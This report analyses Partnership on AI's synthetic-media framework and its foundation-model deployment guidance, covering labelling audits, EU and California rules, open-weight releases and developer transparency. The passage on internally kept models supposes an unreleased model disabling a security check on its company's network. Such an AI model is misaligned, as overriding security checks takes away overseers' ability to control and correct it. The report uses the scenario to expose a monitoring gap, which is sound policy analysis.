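Partnership on AI's *How Google’s research informed its approach to direct disclosure* reports Google's finding that a plain "AI or not" label can sometimes make it harder for people to judge what to trust. Suppose one user posts a photograph of today's flood after sharpening it with AI, and another posts an unedited photograph of a flood from ten years ago and claims it was taken today. A label based only on the use of AI would appear on the honest post but not on the misleading one.

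Google concluded that viewers also need to know where a picture came from, how old it is and where else it has appeared. It recommended prominent labels where deception could do serious harm. On YouTube, for example, most labels are in the expanded description, but videos on sensitive subjects such as health and elections also have one on the video itself, according to a response from Google published by US senator Mark Warner. Google's argument is sound, but it also suits a company that sells AI tools and might prefer discreet labels on their output.

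### PAI's seven themes

In June 2025 Leibowicz and Cardona used the cases to make recommendations under seven themes:

1. Employ people to study the subject and keep policies current. Organisations should review their policies every quarter and test how people in different regions understand labels.
2. Give context instead of a simple AI label. Viewers should be able to see who made an item and how, through signals that look alike on every platform.
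3. Teach people about synthetic media before and while using labels, with campaigns in local languages and special programmes for the old and the young.
4. Put high-risk content first. Companies should have dedicated teams for elections and child sexual abuse material, and governments should consider strict disclosure rules for election media.
5. Write, follow and publish a policy on synthetic media, with examples, regular compliance reports and a way to appeal.
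6. Provide information about the origin of all media, including authentic material, and agree on which edits are important enough to need a label.
7. Use consent to prevent harm, and consult relatives when the person depicted is dead or missing.

The last recommendation reflects the experience of D-ID, a video company that recreated victims of domestic violence for an educational campaign. D-ID asked the victims' families for permission and let them help write the scripts.

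Agreeing on which edits matter will be difficult. The Partnership on AI suggested that colour correction is usually trivial, but not if it changes a politician's skin colour. A platform's software may detect the edit but be unable to determine whether it is trivial.

The call for compliance reports goes further than the Framework. PAI had dropped a proposal from the Framework that platforms publish their error rates. PAI also suggested that organisations consider outside verification for high-stakes uses.

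### How far to trust the cases

The cases are useful evidence of how organisations reasoned and what obstacles they faced. Supporters did not write only about successful uses of AI. OpenAI described a tool that had failed, though it gained little by doing so, and CBC described its refusal to use AI. The cases also exposed gaps in the Framework. The BBC, for instance, wanted to know whether an organisation that both creates and broadcasts synthetic media has extra duties.

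The cases are poor evidence of compliance, because a platform could describe a careful labelling policy without revealing how much AI content it missed. They also don't show that the Framework reduced deception, since PAI did not compare supporters with similar organisations that had not joined, or measure what happened before and after supporters joined.

### Tests by journalists

In October 2025 The Washington Post tested the signals and labels directly. Its reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, checked that it contained C2PA metadata and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the metadata. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic, and viewers had to open the description to see this. The test, described in *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), used a single clip, so it can't establish how often each platform fails.

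Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test that month. It published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 per cent. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and every platform except Instagram had improved. According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images.

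Much of the trouble came from incompatible signals. IPTC, which maintains a common standard for photo metadata, explains in *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) that OpenAI and Google used C2PA while Meta used IPTC's older format. LinkedIn read C2PA but not Meta's signal, and Instagram seemed to do the reverse. Pinterest looked for both but couldn't read the version of C2PA that Google used. IPTC recommended that every generator add both kinds of signal. This would be a fairly easy fix, and PAI had been urging builders and platforms to coordinate since 2023.

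Four of the five platforms belong to supporters of the Framework: YouTube (Google), Instagram (Meta), LinkedIn (Microsoft) and TikTok, which joined at the launch. Pinterest is not a supporter, but it came first in October 2025 and tied for first in March 2026. These results show no advantage for supporters, though five platforms are far too few to prove that the Framework had no effect.

Under the Framework's rule on labels, platforms should disclose synthetic content when they "confidently detect" it. A platform that doesn't read a signal may never confidently detect the content, so even these low scores don't prove that the supporters broke the rule. The rule would be stronger if it also required platforms to look for the common signals.

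The tests were also easier than many real cases, because the journalists were not trying to deceive anyone. Indicator found that saving an AI video on a laptop before uploading it elsewhere could remove the metadata. PAI had chosen not to provide any verification when it launched the Framework, but Claire Leibowicz of PAI told Indicator that the first audit "proves we need rigorous verification".

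### From voluntary labels to law

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of these practices compulsory. Companies that supply generative AI must mark its output in a machine-readable form, and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that they did so. The article also covers some AI-written text, which the Framework leaves out. For obviously artistic or satirical works, a discreet notice is enough.

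The European Commission published the final code of practice on marking and labelling on 20 July 2026, and the duties began to apply on 2 August. Signing is voluntary but gives companies a way to show that they comply. Google announced four days after publication that it would sign. Breaking Article 50 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *Google signs EU AI code* (2026).

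Article 50 does not directly require platforms to label what their users upload, and the journalists found many of the failures in those uploads. California has addressed this with a law signed in October 2025, which requires large platforms to make information about the origin of content "conspicuously available", as The Washington Post reported. That duty starts in January 2027. The state's earlier AI Transparency Act covers the companies that supply the generators, and its main duties were due to start in August 2026. David Evan Harris, who helped write that act, told Indicator that the March 2026 audit confirmed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously".

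PAI's distinction between direct and indirect disclosure appears in both the European and Californian rules under other names. California calls the two kinds "manifest" and "latent", and the AI Act refers to machine-readable marking. The similarity is weak evidence of influence, because watermarks and visible labels were familiar ideas before PAI wrote about them. In April 2021, almost two years before the Framework, the Commission's first draft of the AI Act included a requirement to label deepfakes. PAI's advice to label creative works more gently also resembles the European rule, but PAI published it in March 2024, after negotiators had agreed on the act's text.

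In an interview for Content Authenticity Initiative's *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?*, Leibowicz said that US agencies and legislators had incorporated PAI's guidance on synthetic media, as had others in Britain and Europe. She also said that PAI had "greatly shaped" the work of a group on synthetic content at NIST, the US standards agency. The NIST claim is plausible, since PAI took part in the agency's AI safety work. However, she did not name a law or provision that came from the Framework.

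California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI companies to give the public a free tool for checking whether their systems made a piece of content, although they may limit access for security reasons. This is more open than PAI's staff had recommended in 2021, when Leibowicz and her co-authors argued for restricting access to the best detectors. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies. It found them for six and fooled all but one.

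## What the 2023 guidance on deploying foundation models recommends

PAI's 2021 white paper dealt with publishing research and left deployment for later. PAI returned to deployment at the end of 2022, and on 24 October 2023 it released "Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment" for public comment. The guidance is for model providers, the organisations that train foundation models. It covers a provider's model and its own chatbot or other interface, but not the products that other companies build on the model. PAI started with providers because their choices affect everyone who builds on their models, and because providers had few rules or shared practices to follow.

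### Who wrote it

In late 2022 PAI formed a steering committee on safety-critical AI. Its members came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, the ACLU, the philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network and several research institutes, according to PAI's *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility*. The committee met for several months before PAI announced the project. *PAI Is Collaboratively Developing Shared Protocols for Large-Scale AI Model Safety* explains that PAI would begin with deployment because how a company releases a model affects how far it spreads and what harm follows. IBM hosted the first workshop on 11 and 12 April 2023, as announced in PAI's *Responsible Generative AI. Let’s get started …*.

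Over the summer, PAI developed the text with a working group of 15 people, two of them from PAI. Eight of the other 13 worked for companies that train models, the kind of company the recommendations are for: Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other five came from research institutes and think tanks, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Apple's member, Jerremy Holland, also chaired PAI's board, although the board has no say over the content of projects.

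Madhulika Srikumar, who led PAI's work on AI safety, ran the project, and more than 40 institutions contributed to it in some way. PAI added its usual disclaimer, and outsiders can't tell who asked for or resisted a given recommendation.

Until the summer of 2023, PAI called the planned document "Shared Protocols". The final name is less demanding, and PAI wrote that it did not intend the text as "a comprehensive set of instructions for implementation".

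PAI released the Guidance in London eight days before the British government's AI Safety Summit opened, hoping to inform the governments meeting there. According to Partnership on AI's *UK AI Safety Summit*, a US executive order on AI and the G7's code of conduct came out in the days between. The public had until 15 January 2024 to comment on the Guidance. In the announcement by the Partnership on AI (2023), Esha Bhandari of the ACLU, who sat on the steering committee, called the text "a critical contribution to public discussion" and wrote that updated regulation was urgently needed.

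### Choosing a model type and a release type

PAI published the Guidance as a form on its website. The provider selects a type of model and a type of release, and the website displays a list drawn from 22 guidelines. The table gives PAI's test questions in shortened form, with the number of guidelines for each combination.

| Model type | Open: does the release include at least the weights? | Restricted: can people use the model only through an API or another service that the provider controls? | Closed: can only staff and a few outside testers use it? | Research: does the release demonstrate research, need much more work before commercial use, or perform worse than commercial models? |
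|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Specialised:** Is it for one narrow task? Is it less useful in other contexts? Is the risk of misuse lower? | 10 | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| **Advanced:** Can it make content that people struggle to tell from reality? Could it help with impersonation, disinformation or attacks? Is it useful in many contexts? Does it handle several media, such as text and images? | 19 | 19 | 5 | 10 |
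| **Frontier:** Is it significantly more capable than the current best? Does it use far more parameters or computing power than is standard? Does it show more self-learning than current AI? Can it carry out commands or act directly in the real world? | No list | 22 | 8 | 13 |

When there are several questions, one "yes" can be enough. If a model fits more than one type, the provider should choose the more capable type.

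These rules can produce odd results. PAI's only example of a specialised model is a music generator. If listeners can't tell its songs from recordings of real musicians, the generator meets a criterion for advanced models, and PAI's rule for doubtful cases moves it into that category. The number of guidelines for an open release then rises from 10 to 19. PAI put GPT-4, ChatGPT and Claude in the same category. Its one example of a frontier model was "extremely large multimodal models".

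PAI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* gives a sensible reason for tailoring the lists, which is that research releases that demonstrate a technique need fewer precautions than products that could affect millions of people. But the table only partly matches PAI's description of the lists as more extensive for more widely available releases. Open and restricted releases of advanced models have 19 guidelines each, and an open release of a specialised model has one fewer than a restricted release. The missing guideline concerns helping outsiders inspect the model and its training data. Outsiders can already inspect a model whose weights are public, although they may still know nothing about the data.

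PAI's guideline on supporting outside inspection is also inconsistent. For restricted releases, it is part of the minimum for specialised and frontier models but optional for advanced ones. A company that offers a music generator through an API therefore has a firmer duty to allow inspection than a company that offers GPT-4. PAI gives no reason for this difference, which looks like a drafting error.

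Providers also indicate on the form whether the release is a significant update. An update counts if it drastically improves the model, creates new risks that need evaluation, or meaningfully expands what people can do with the model, whether beneficial or harmful. PAI's examples are adding video to a text-only model and connecting a model to live databases. PAI defines such updates as "necessitating renewed governance", but only encourages providers to renew their processes "as needed". The rule also applies to each update separately, so a provider could make ten small improvements that together transform a model without reaching PAI's threshold for a new review.

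### The 22 guidelines

PAI groups the guidelines into three stages and a set that applies throughout a model's life:

- **Research and development (five).** Providers should look for new kinds of risk, build the model in cautious steps, protect it against theft and tampering, write a "pre-systems card" and set up a system for managing risk.
- **Before deployment (six).** They should test the model themselves, let outsiders test it, and carry out red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model fail or cause harm. They should also publish test results and a "key ingredient list", write instructions for other developers, and add safeguards against unsafe use.
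- **After deployment (four).** They should monitor the model, report incidents, plan how to withdraw it, and help develop standards for reports on usage and violations.
- **Effects on society (seven).** They should support outside inspection, treat data workers fairly, assess effects on human rights, accept feedback, measure environmental costs, provide ways to disclose synthetic content, and warn of severe effects on jobs.

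The list is broad because PAI wanted to address people who worry about different harms. Srikumar said the Guidance "bridges different outlooks on risks among the AI scientific and ethics communities". It therefore covers bias and data labelers' wages as well as AI help with biological weapons.

Five guidelines appear in every list: looking for new risks, security, risk management, internal testing and fair treatment of workers. Closed models, whether specialised or advanced, have only these five. A company that keeps a chatbot as capable as GPT-4 for its own staff therefore has the same guidelines as a company with a private music generator, but it must follow more of the practices under them to meet the Guidance.

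Each guideline contains baseline practices, recommended practices or both. The baseline is the "suggested minimum" for meeting the Guidance, and the recommended practices go further "where applicable". A provider can therefore claim to follow the Guidance while doing only the minimum. For transparency reports, for example, the minimum is to take part in joint efforts to agree on a standard. Publishing a report is only a recommended practice, so a provider could meet the guideline without publishing one.

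### Planning, testing and withdrawing a model

Many AI companies release a model with a system card that describes the model's tests and known risks. PAI's "pre-systems card" is a plan that the provider writes before research begins. It covers the approach to training data, the planned tests and safety evaluations, the company's responsible AI practices and the development team. The provider updates it as work proceeds and submits it to regulators where the law requires it.

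Beyond the minimum, PAI also recommends that the provider write a "safety case" explaining why the model is safe enough to develop. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides such a case into four parts: the objectives a system must meet to be safe enough, arguments that it meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which they hold. Evidence is difficult to provide before the model exists, because the provider can't test it and would have to rely on forecasts and on tests of earlier or smaller models.

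An early plan would let others compare what a company promised with what it did. If a provider planned six weeks of safety tests and finished in two, a reader of the card could ask why. But PAI's minimum does not include publishing the card, and PAI only recommends sharing it with independent experts, so a company might never share it unless a regulator requires it to.

PAI may also ask for the pre-systems card too late. It tells providers that release a model in phases to choose the current phase and return to the form as their plans progress. A company that builds a frontier model for internal use would start with the checklist for closed models, and that checklist has no pre-systems card in PAI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024). If the company later decided to sell access, PAI would ask for a plan that the company should have written before the research began. The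 original website confusingly prints the text about the card under the closed checklist's security heading, probably by mistake.

Responsible iteration applies the idea of staged release to development as well. In what PAI calls internal iteration, the provider first forecasts what the model will be able to do. It then trains and tests a smaller version, fixes any problems and revises the forecast before training a larger one. In external iteration, the provider tries the finished model in limited, experimental settings before considering full deployment.

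Suppose a company expects a small model not to find security flaws in software, but the model finds several. The company then has reason to doubt its forecast for the full-size model and to test that ability more carefully. PAI doesn't specify how large a surprise should delay the next training run. It described iteration as an emerging and less-explored safeguard, so it had little experience on which to base a rule.

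For restricted frontier models, PAI wants evaluators from outside the company to have enough access, computing power and time to test the model before deployment. This is an improvement on the advanced list, which asks only for "controlled access". But the provider still chooses the evaluators and decides how much time is enough, so it could rush them. The provider should also fix the problems they find and publish the methods and results, unless publication would be too risky. PAI acknowledged that thorough auditing by outsiders remained an unsolved problem.

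For incident reporting, PAI asks providers at a minimum to set up secure channels through which their staff and outsiders can report safety problems, and to notify regulators and partners of critical incidents "according to established criteria". PAI did not supply the criteria and noted that practice was still emerging. The minimum does not include telling the public, but PAI also recommends contributing anonymised data to shared collections of incidents, which could help other providers notice that they have the same problem.

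In its decommissioning guideline, PAI recommends that providers decide in advance when they would withdraw a model. For restricted releases, it distinguishes between restricting a model to fewer uses, suspending all use temporarily while the provider makes repairs, and retiring the model from service permanently. A company that found its chatbot giving dangerous medical advice might first block health questions, then suspend the whole model if the block failed. Each company writes its own criteria for these decisions.

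### Frontier models with open weights

Only frontier models with restricted release are subject to all 22 guidelines. For a frontier model with open release, the website displays two short paragraphs instead of a list of guidelines. PAI recommends that providers "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" because such models may have capabilities that nobody has tested enough in use. It adds that open access may become viable over time "if adequate safeguards are demonstrated".

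*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes how this could work. The developer first offers the model through an API, either to trusted partners or to the public, and looks for dangerous capabilities. After a period of use and perhaps more safety training, it releases the weights if it is confident that the systemic risk is minimal. This order makes sense because only the release of the weights is irreversible.

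PAI does not explain what would count as an adequate safeguard, how long the restricted stage should last or who should judge the results. Boucher, a blogger with a background in trust and safety, selected this combination and summed up the resulting guidance as "don't do that". He objected that communities of users should be free to make their own plans for safety. His summary is slightly too strong, since PAI did not rule out open release later, but the page had no further guidance for a provider that disagreed with PAI.

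PAI may have worried that a list would look like approval. Leaving it out is still awkward, because a provider that goes ahead anyway gets no advice on reducing the risk. The provider could combine the list for open release of advanced models with the three extra frontier guidelines (the pre-systems card, responsible iteration and the warning about jobs), but PAI doesn't suggest this.

PAI and its supporters nevertheless presented the Guidance's coverage of open models as a strength. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research and vice-chair of PAI's board, called it one of the most comprehensive frameworks for building and deploying models through an open approach. *PAI Response to NTIA RFC Open Foundation Models* (2024), PAI's comment to a US government agency, described the Guidance as covering specialised to frontier models and "from fully closed models to fully open models".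 Each range is accurate separately, but the Guidance does not cover the most capable models when their weights are open.

### A voice-cloning model and a frontier chatbot

Suppose a start-up publishes the weights of a model that can copy anyone's voice from a short recording. PAI lists voice impersonation among its examples of advanced models, and the public weights make this an open release. The start-up therefore has 19 guidelines to follow.

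A large company, meanwhile, offers a chatbot through an API. The chatbot counts as a frontier model because it is far more capable than any other on the market and can book travel and send emails for its users. All 22 guidelines apply because it is a frontier model with restricted release. The table compares some of the minimum practices.

| Subject | Voice-cloning model with open weights | Frontier chatbot behind an API |
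|---|---|---|
| Before training | Look for new risks, secure the project and set up risk management | The same, plus a pre-systems card and a forecast of the model's abilities |
| Building | No guideline on building in steps | Start with smaller versions, then try the finished model in limited settings |
| Special tests | Check whether people could remove the safety features after release, for example by further training | Give outside evaluators enough access, computing power and time |
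| Preventing misuse | Publish a licence that forbids harmful uses, and build in safety features that are hard to remove | Publish terms of use, check customers' identity or eligibility, limit how much they use the model and filter content |
| Monitoring | Follow what users report, for example on GitHub and forums | Monitor performance, misuse and risks from combining the chatbot with other models |
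| Withdrawal | Decide when to stop hosting the model or change its licence | Decide when to restrict, suspend or retire it |
| Publication | Publish the key ingredient list | Publish it, but leave out details that would be too dangerous |

The start-up can do most to prevent harm before release. Afterwards, a fraudster can run the model privately and is unlikely to discuss it on a forum, and the victim may not know which model made the fake voice. This makes the test for removable safety features valuable. PAI does not include that test in the lists for restricted advanced or frontier models. If the start-up finds that a competent programmer can strip out the watermark in an afternoon, PAI asks it to address the risk and change its plans, which might mean offering the model only through an API or adding a warning to the licence.

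None of the 19 guidelines recommends that the start-up make sure people have agreed to have their voices cloned. The guideline on synthetic content refers providers to PAI's synthetic media framework, which doesn't make builders responsible for consent either. If the start-up chose an API instead, it would still have 19 guidelines, but they would include checking customers and limiting their use, which could help it notice someone cloning hundreds of voices.

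The chatbot company has much more control over its model. It can see how customers use the service and suspend the model within minutes. It also controls most of the evidence about whether the model is safe, so outsiders depend more on its reports and on the access it gives evaluators. In 2024 PAI added advice for the companies that adapt and host open models, because a provider like the start-up can do little alone.

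### What the wording leaves open

The Guidance sets no numerical threshold for deciding which models need more care, though the US executive order that followed within a week set one based on computing power. PAI wrote that it wanted to avoid treating size or generality alone as a measure of risk. The voice-cloning model supports this, since a fairly small model can do serious harm. But PAI could have used a figure as one test among several. Without one, two companies could honestly disagree about whether the same training run "greatly" exceeded current standards, and nobody could show that either was wrong.

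Three of the four tests for frontier models compare a model with the current best or with current standards, so its category can depend on when it comes out. Suppose one company releases a model far ahead of its rivals, and a second company matches it six months later. The second model could do the same harm as the first, but it is no better than the current best. Unless it can act in the real world, its maker could classify it as advanced and skip the pre-systems card, the cautious development and the warning about jobs.

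A relative definition has some merit, because people learn how a new kind of model behaves once it is in use, and a fixed definition would eventually cover ordinary products. But the second company benefits from that experience only if the first has shared what it learned. Even then, the second company must test its own safeguards, because the first company's experience is little guide to how well they work.

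The fourth test, whether the model can act in the real world, has the opposite problem because it doesn't depend on the current best models. Read literally, it would count any weak chatbot that can send an email as a frontier model. The Partnership on AI observed that by November 2024 companies were increasingly building models into assistants, or "agents", that would eventually perform complex tasks. Under PAI's checklists from that month, a model "could be" a frontier model if it meets "at least some" of the criteria. This wording avoids automatically including weak chatbots, but it makes the category even less definite.

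PAI uses the phrase "as appropriate" mainly for specialised models and research releases. The provider of an experimental chatbot, for instance, should publish its key ingredient list "as appropriate". Some flexibility is reasonable there, since a small university team can't do everything that Google can. The lists for frontier models more often use the word "sufficient". Outside evaluators should have "sufficient" access, and a provider may withhold findings that carry "sufficient risk of harm". The provider decides what is sufficient in each case. PAI is also loose about the key ingredient list, saying only what it "can include", such as the computing power and training data. The clearest standard in the Guidance is that providers should pay data workers above the local living wage, which an outsider could check.

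The guidance's most serious omission is a rule for when to halt deployment. When PAI announced the project in April 2023, it listed "the possibility of halting deployment" among the steps worth considering. The finished text requires many tests but specifies no result that should prevent a release. After each kind of test, providers are to address the risks found and "adapt deployment plans accordingly".

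Suppose red teamers get the frontier chatbot to help plan a serious cyberattack in 6 of 100 attempts, and a filter reduces that to 2. Under the Guidance, the company could then release the model, limit it to approved customers or cancel the launch. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), published three months before the Guidance, connects results to decisions more closely. If assessments find that a model poses severe risks in some uses but is safe in others, the paper recommends measures such as identity checks, limits on further training and bans on certain applications. People could still disagree about which risks are severe, but a company that found one would know what kinds of measures to apply.

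In ten of the eleven lists in PAI's Guidance, the minimum for risk management includes guidelines on "when a model should not be released". A company that follows the Guidance should therefore have its own rules for when to withhold a model, and different rules may suit different models. But PAI doesn't ask companies to publish these rules. Sharing information about internal risk management is only a recommended practice, and only for frontier models, so a company could break its own rule or quietly change it before a launch without outsiders finding out.

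## How the deployment guidance was revised and whether developers followed it

PAI planned to release an updated version of the Guidance in 2024, after a public comment period. Commenters pointed out that responsibility for safety extended beyond the companies that train models, because so many other people now adapted and distributed them. PAI responded with additional documents and seems to have changed little in the original. The 22 guidelines kept their titles, and in July 2026 PAI's website still had the same two paragraphs on open-weight frontier models.

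### Sharing out the work on open models

On 11 April 2024, PAI held a workshop on open models with GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where programmers share code. Three months later, *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) mapped everyone involved in making an open model and bringing it to users. It listed 15 safeguards and divided them among four groups.

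| Group | Examples | What it can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model providers** train the model | Meta (Llama 3), Mistral | Filter training data, test whether others can remove the safety features, write a licence, release in stages | They see little of how people use the model after release |
| **Model adapters** train it further for a purpose | The makers of Vicuna and Meditron, two versions of Llama | Test the new version and add filters that suit its purpose | Small teams may lack the money |
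| **Hosting services** make models available | Hugging Face, GitHub, Civitai | Handle complaints, hide or remove models, suspend accounts | They can't monitor copies that people run on their own computers |
| **Application developers** build products on it | Midjourney | Label the output, monitor use, act against abusive users | Monitoring is costly and can intrude on privacy |

The groups could work together to limit fake sexual images of real people, for example. The provider can screen its training data for harmful content, and the adapter can add a filter. A hosting service can remove model versions tailored to make such images. An app developer can detect the images and let users report them, and social networks can limit their spread. People who have already downloaded a tailored version can still use it, so the later steps matter even if the earlier ones work well.

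The work is divided less evenly than the table suggests. Providers lead on 12 of the 15 safeguards, application developers on six, hosting services on five and adapters on only one, even though an adapter can remove a provider's safety features through further training. Srikumar and colleagues expected that adapters might need closer attention from policymakers as their part of the industry matured. They also distinguished misuse from recklessness. Better instructions help a careless adapter but do little about a malicious one, who may be easier to stop through outside measures such as security at biological laboratories.

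Several of the safeguards are weak. Usually only the rights holder or its agent can enforce a licence, and a strict licence may drive users to models with fewer conditions. Hosting services can punish registered users who upload a harmful model more easily than people who download it. PAI considered having hosts review a model's documentation before accepting it, but warned that this might turn them from neutral platforms into publishers. GitHub had an interest in that question as a host, but in *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024) it said it supported the work because policymakers often understood API access better than open collaboration.

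According to the analysis, nobody had yet defined the level of risk at which a developer should hold back a model's weights. This remained the largest gap in PAI's advice on open models.

### Three checklists and the missing case reports

In November 2024 PAI published three checklists, partly to inform the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The checklist for restricted frontier models contains all 22 guidelines. For open models in the advanced category, PAI replaced the earlier 19 guidelines with the 15 safeguards from July.

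This change helps providers, adapters and hosts see their own duties, but the new checklist drops the 2023 guidelines on paying data workers a living wage, assessing effects on human rights and measuring environmental impact. It also no longer separates minimum practices from further recommendations. Because PAI kept the older list on its website, the provider of an open model can choose between two versions of its advice.

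PAI had also promised a group that would apply the Guidance and publish case examples or analysis every year, much as supporters of its synthetic media framework did. These reports seem never to have appeared. In August 2026, PAI's *Safe Foundation Model Deployment* page listed six publications, the latest from November 2024, and none was a case report. The OECD lists the Guidance in its catalogue of AI tools and invites users to describe their experience, but the entry has no examples of use.

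### What developers disclosed

PAI reviewed what companies had published. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* (Pratt and Tanjaya, 2025) found that providers collected some information about their models' effects after release but generally did not share it. Anthropic's reports on how people used its models were an early exception.

The follow-up, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), covered 13 providers. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek among them. PAI judged that the leading companies had made significant progress on sharing usage information and moderate progress on incident reports, user feedback and research into social effects. Other providers had made limited progress on reporting incidents. PAI's summary rates their progress on sharing usage information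 as "limited" in one place and "moderate" in another. These ratings measure change since 2025, so a company that had disclosed almost nothing could improve a lot and still disclose little.

The review did not cover testing before release, where practice is closest to the Guidance. By 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were publishing system cards with results from their own tests, red teaming and some outside evaluations. Their safety frameworks described dangerous capabilities that would require stronger safeguards. These documents match PAI's guidelines on testing and risk management, but they were not always published on time, as the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro's late safety report showed.

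Three of PAI's other guidelines have had less success:

- **The pre-systems card.** No leading developer is known to have published one. A safety framework is the nearest equivalent, but it sets general rules for a company's future models and does not record the plan for a particular model before work on it begins.
- **Warnings about jobs.** PAI found that the public had more information than ever about possible effects on work, including signs of risk to entry-level workers. But its guideline also asks companies to decide in advance which risks are severe enough to disclose, and to consult affected communities on that threshold. PAI's summary names no company that has done so.
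- **Environmental costs.** Some providers report them, but in different ways, which makes comparison difficult. *Who Evaluates AI’s Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers' reporting on the environment had declined over time.

Interviews for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* suggest this was because developers often gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped a product win customers or satisfied a regulator. Safety tests can do both, but carbon emissions figures rarely attract customers. This explanation also fits the lack of disclosure about data workers. Their treatment is in all of PAI's original lists, but PAI found that providers had not published research on worker abuse or how they source labour.

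Transparency about foundation models also fell in 2025 after improving the year before, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that only seven of 13 companies submitted their own transparency reports for an index that December. The researchers prepared the other six, including those for Anthropic and DeepSeek.

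### Open releases since 2023

PAI advised developers of frontier models to start with restricted access. On 23 July 2024, twelve days after the value-chain analysis, Meta released Llama 3.1 and let people download the weights immediately. It described the largest version, which has 405 billion parameters, as a frontier-level model. The Chinese company DeepSeek did much the same with its reasoning model R1 in January 2025.

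Neither release clearly went against PAI's advice. Both models were close to the best closed models of the time but did not greatly surpass them, so under most of PAI's tests they counted as advanced, a category for which PAI accepted open release. Since open models have generally trailed the best closed ones, the advice would rarely have restrained anyone. Llama 3.1 shows the weakness of this approach, because Meta trained the largest version with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the EU's threshold for extra duties.

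PAI's test of whether a model can act in the real world is stricter. Srikumar and colleagues repeated it in July 2024 when explaining which models should start with restricted access. A year later, Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released the weights of Kimi K2 and promoted the model for use in agents. Read literally, the test probably makes this a frontier release that skipped the restricted stage, though it would also classify many weaker models as frontier.

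The companies differed more over licences. Meta's licence forbids a list of harmful uses, as PAI recommends. DeepSeek chose the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence with no such restrictions. PAI had foreseen that users might prefer models with fewer conditions but had no remedy.

OpenAI's testing matched PAI's advice most closely. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate what a malicious actor could achieve by adapting the models. PAI had recommended this kind of test, but so had others, and OpenAI had its own reasons to run it.

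### Models that companies keep for themselves

Leading companies now have stronger models than those they offer to the public. The Partnership on AI's November 2024 checklist has eight guidelines for frontier models in closed development. They cover new risks, cautious development, security, risk management, internal testing, red teaming, data workers and environmental costs. A company that followed all eight would have outsiders attack its model and would protect the weights against theft.

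The closed checklist leaves out monitoring, incident reporting and plans for withdrawing the model. If a company let an unreleased model write and run code on the company's network, and the model disabled a security check, the company would have no guideline on watching for this or reporting it. PAI asks the company to disclose its red-teaming results in line with "guidance below on public reporting", but the checklist contains no such guidance.

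PAI was also unclear about what "closed" deployment means. Its website limits the category to models that only staff and a few outside testers can use. But in its advice to the EU, PAI described closed deployment as building a model into products without releasing it separately, and expected this to become more common. Under that description, a provider could follow the shortest of the three checklists even if its model affected millions of customers. Companies that use powerful models internally, or build them into products, need monitoring as much as those that sell access.

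### Commitments to governments and the EU code

Governments obtained their own promises from developers before and after PAI released the Guidance. The table compares which models each instrument covers and what happens when the risk is too high.

| Instrument | Models it covers | Rule for stopping | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **White House commitments**, July 2023 | For promises about particular models, those more powerful than the best at the time | None | No specific penalty |
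| **PAI's Guidance**, October 2023 | All foundation models, with the most guidelines for restricted frontier models | Each company writes its own and need not publish it | None |
| **Seoul commitments**, May 2024 | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced | Companies publish thresholds and promise not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below them | None |
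| **EU code of practice**, July 2025 | All general-purpose models, with safety duties for those posing systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Providers set criteria and proceed only if the systemic risks are acceptable | Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind the code is binding |

The Seoul commitments improve on the Guidance in two ways. They cover a company whose model only matches the best existing one, while PAI would often have moved such a model to the less demanding category. They also connect test results to a decision. Companies still choose their own thresholds, but outsiders can read them and object.

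The main advantage of PAI's Guidance is its breadth. It gives advice on data workers, jobs and specialised models, while the Seoul commitments concentrate on severe risks. It also gives specific tasks to model adapters and hosting services. PAI advised the EU to do the same in its code, vary the code's demands by model and release type, and allow for regular revision. The code's first draft was already public, but PAI did not compare it with the Guidance point by point.

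The final code partly matches PAI's position. It sets additional duties for the riskiest models but still applies only to model providers. The European Commission's guidelines treat anyone who adapts a model as a new provider only if the change is substantial, and suggest a threshold of one-third of the computation used to train the original. Most adaptations use far less, so the code does not include PAI's wider division of responsibility.

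Legal force also affected companies' willingness to sign. Meta had helped draft the Guidance and publicly praised it, but in July 2025 it refused to sign the EU code, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Companies can support PAI's Guidance without taking on that legal uncertainty.

### Agreement without a clear line of influence

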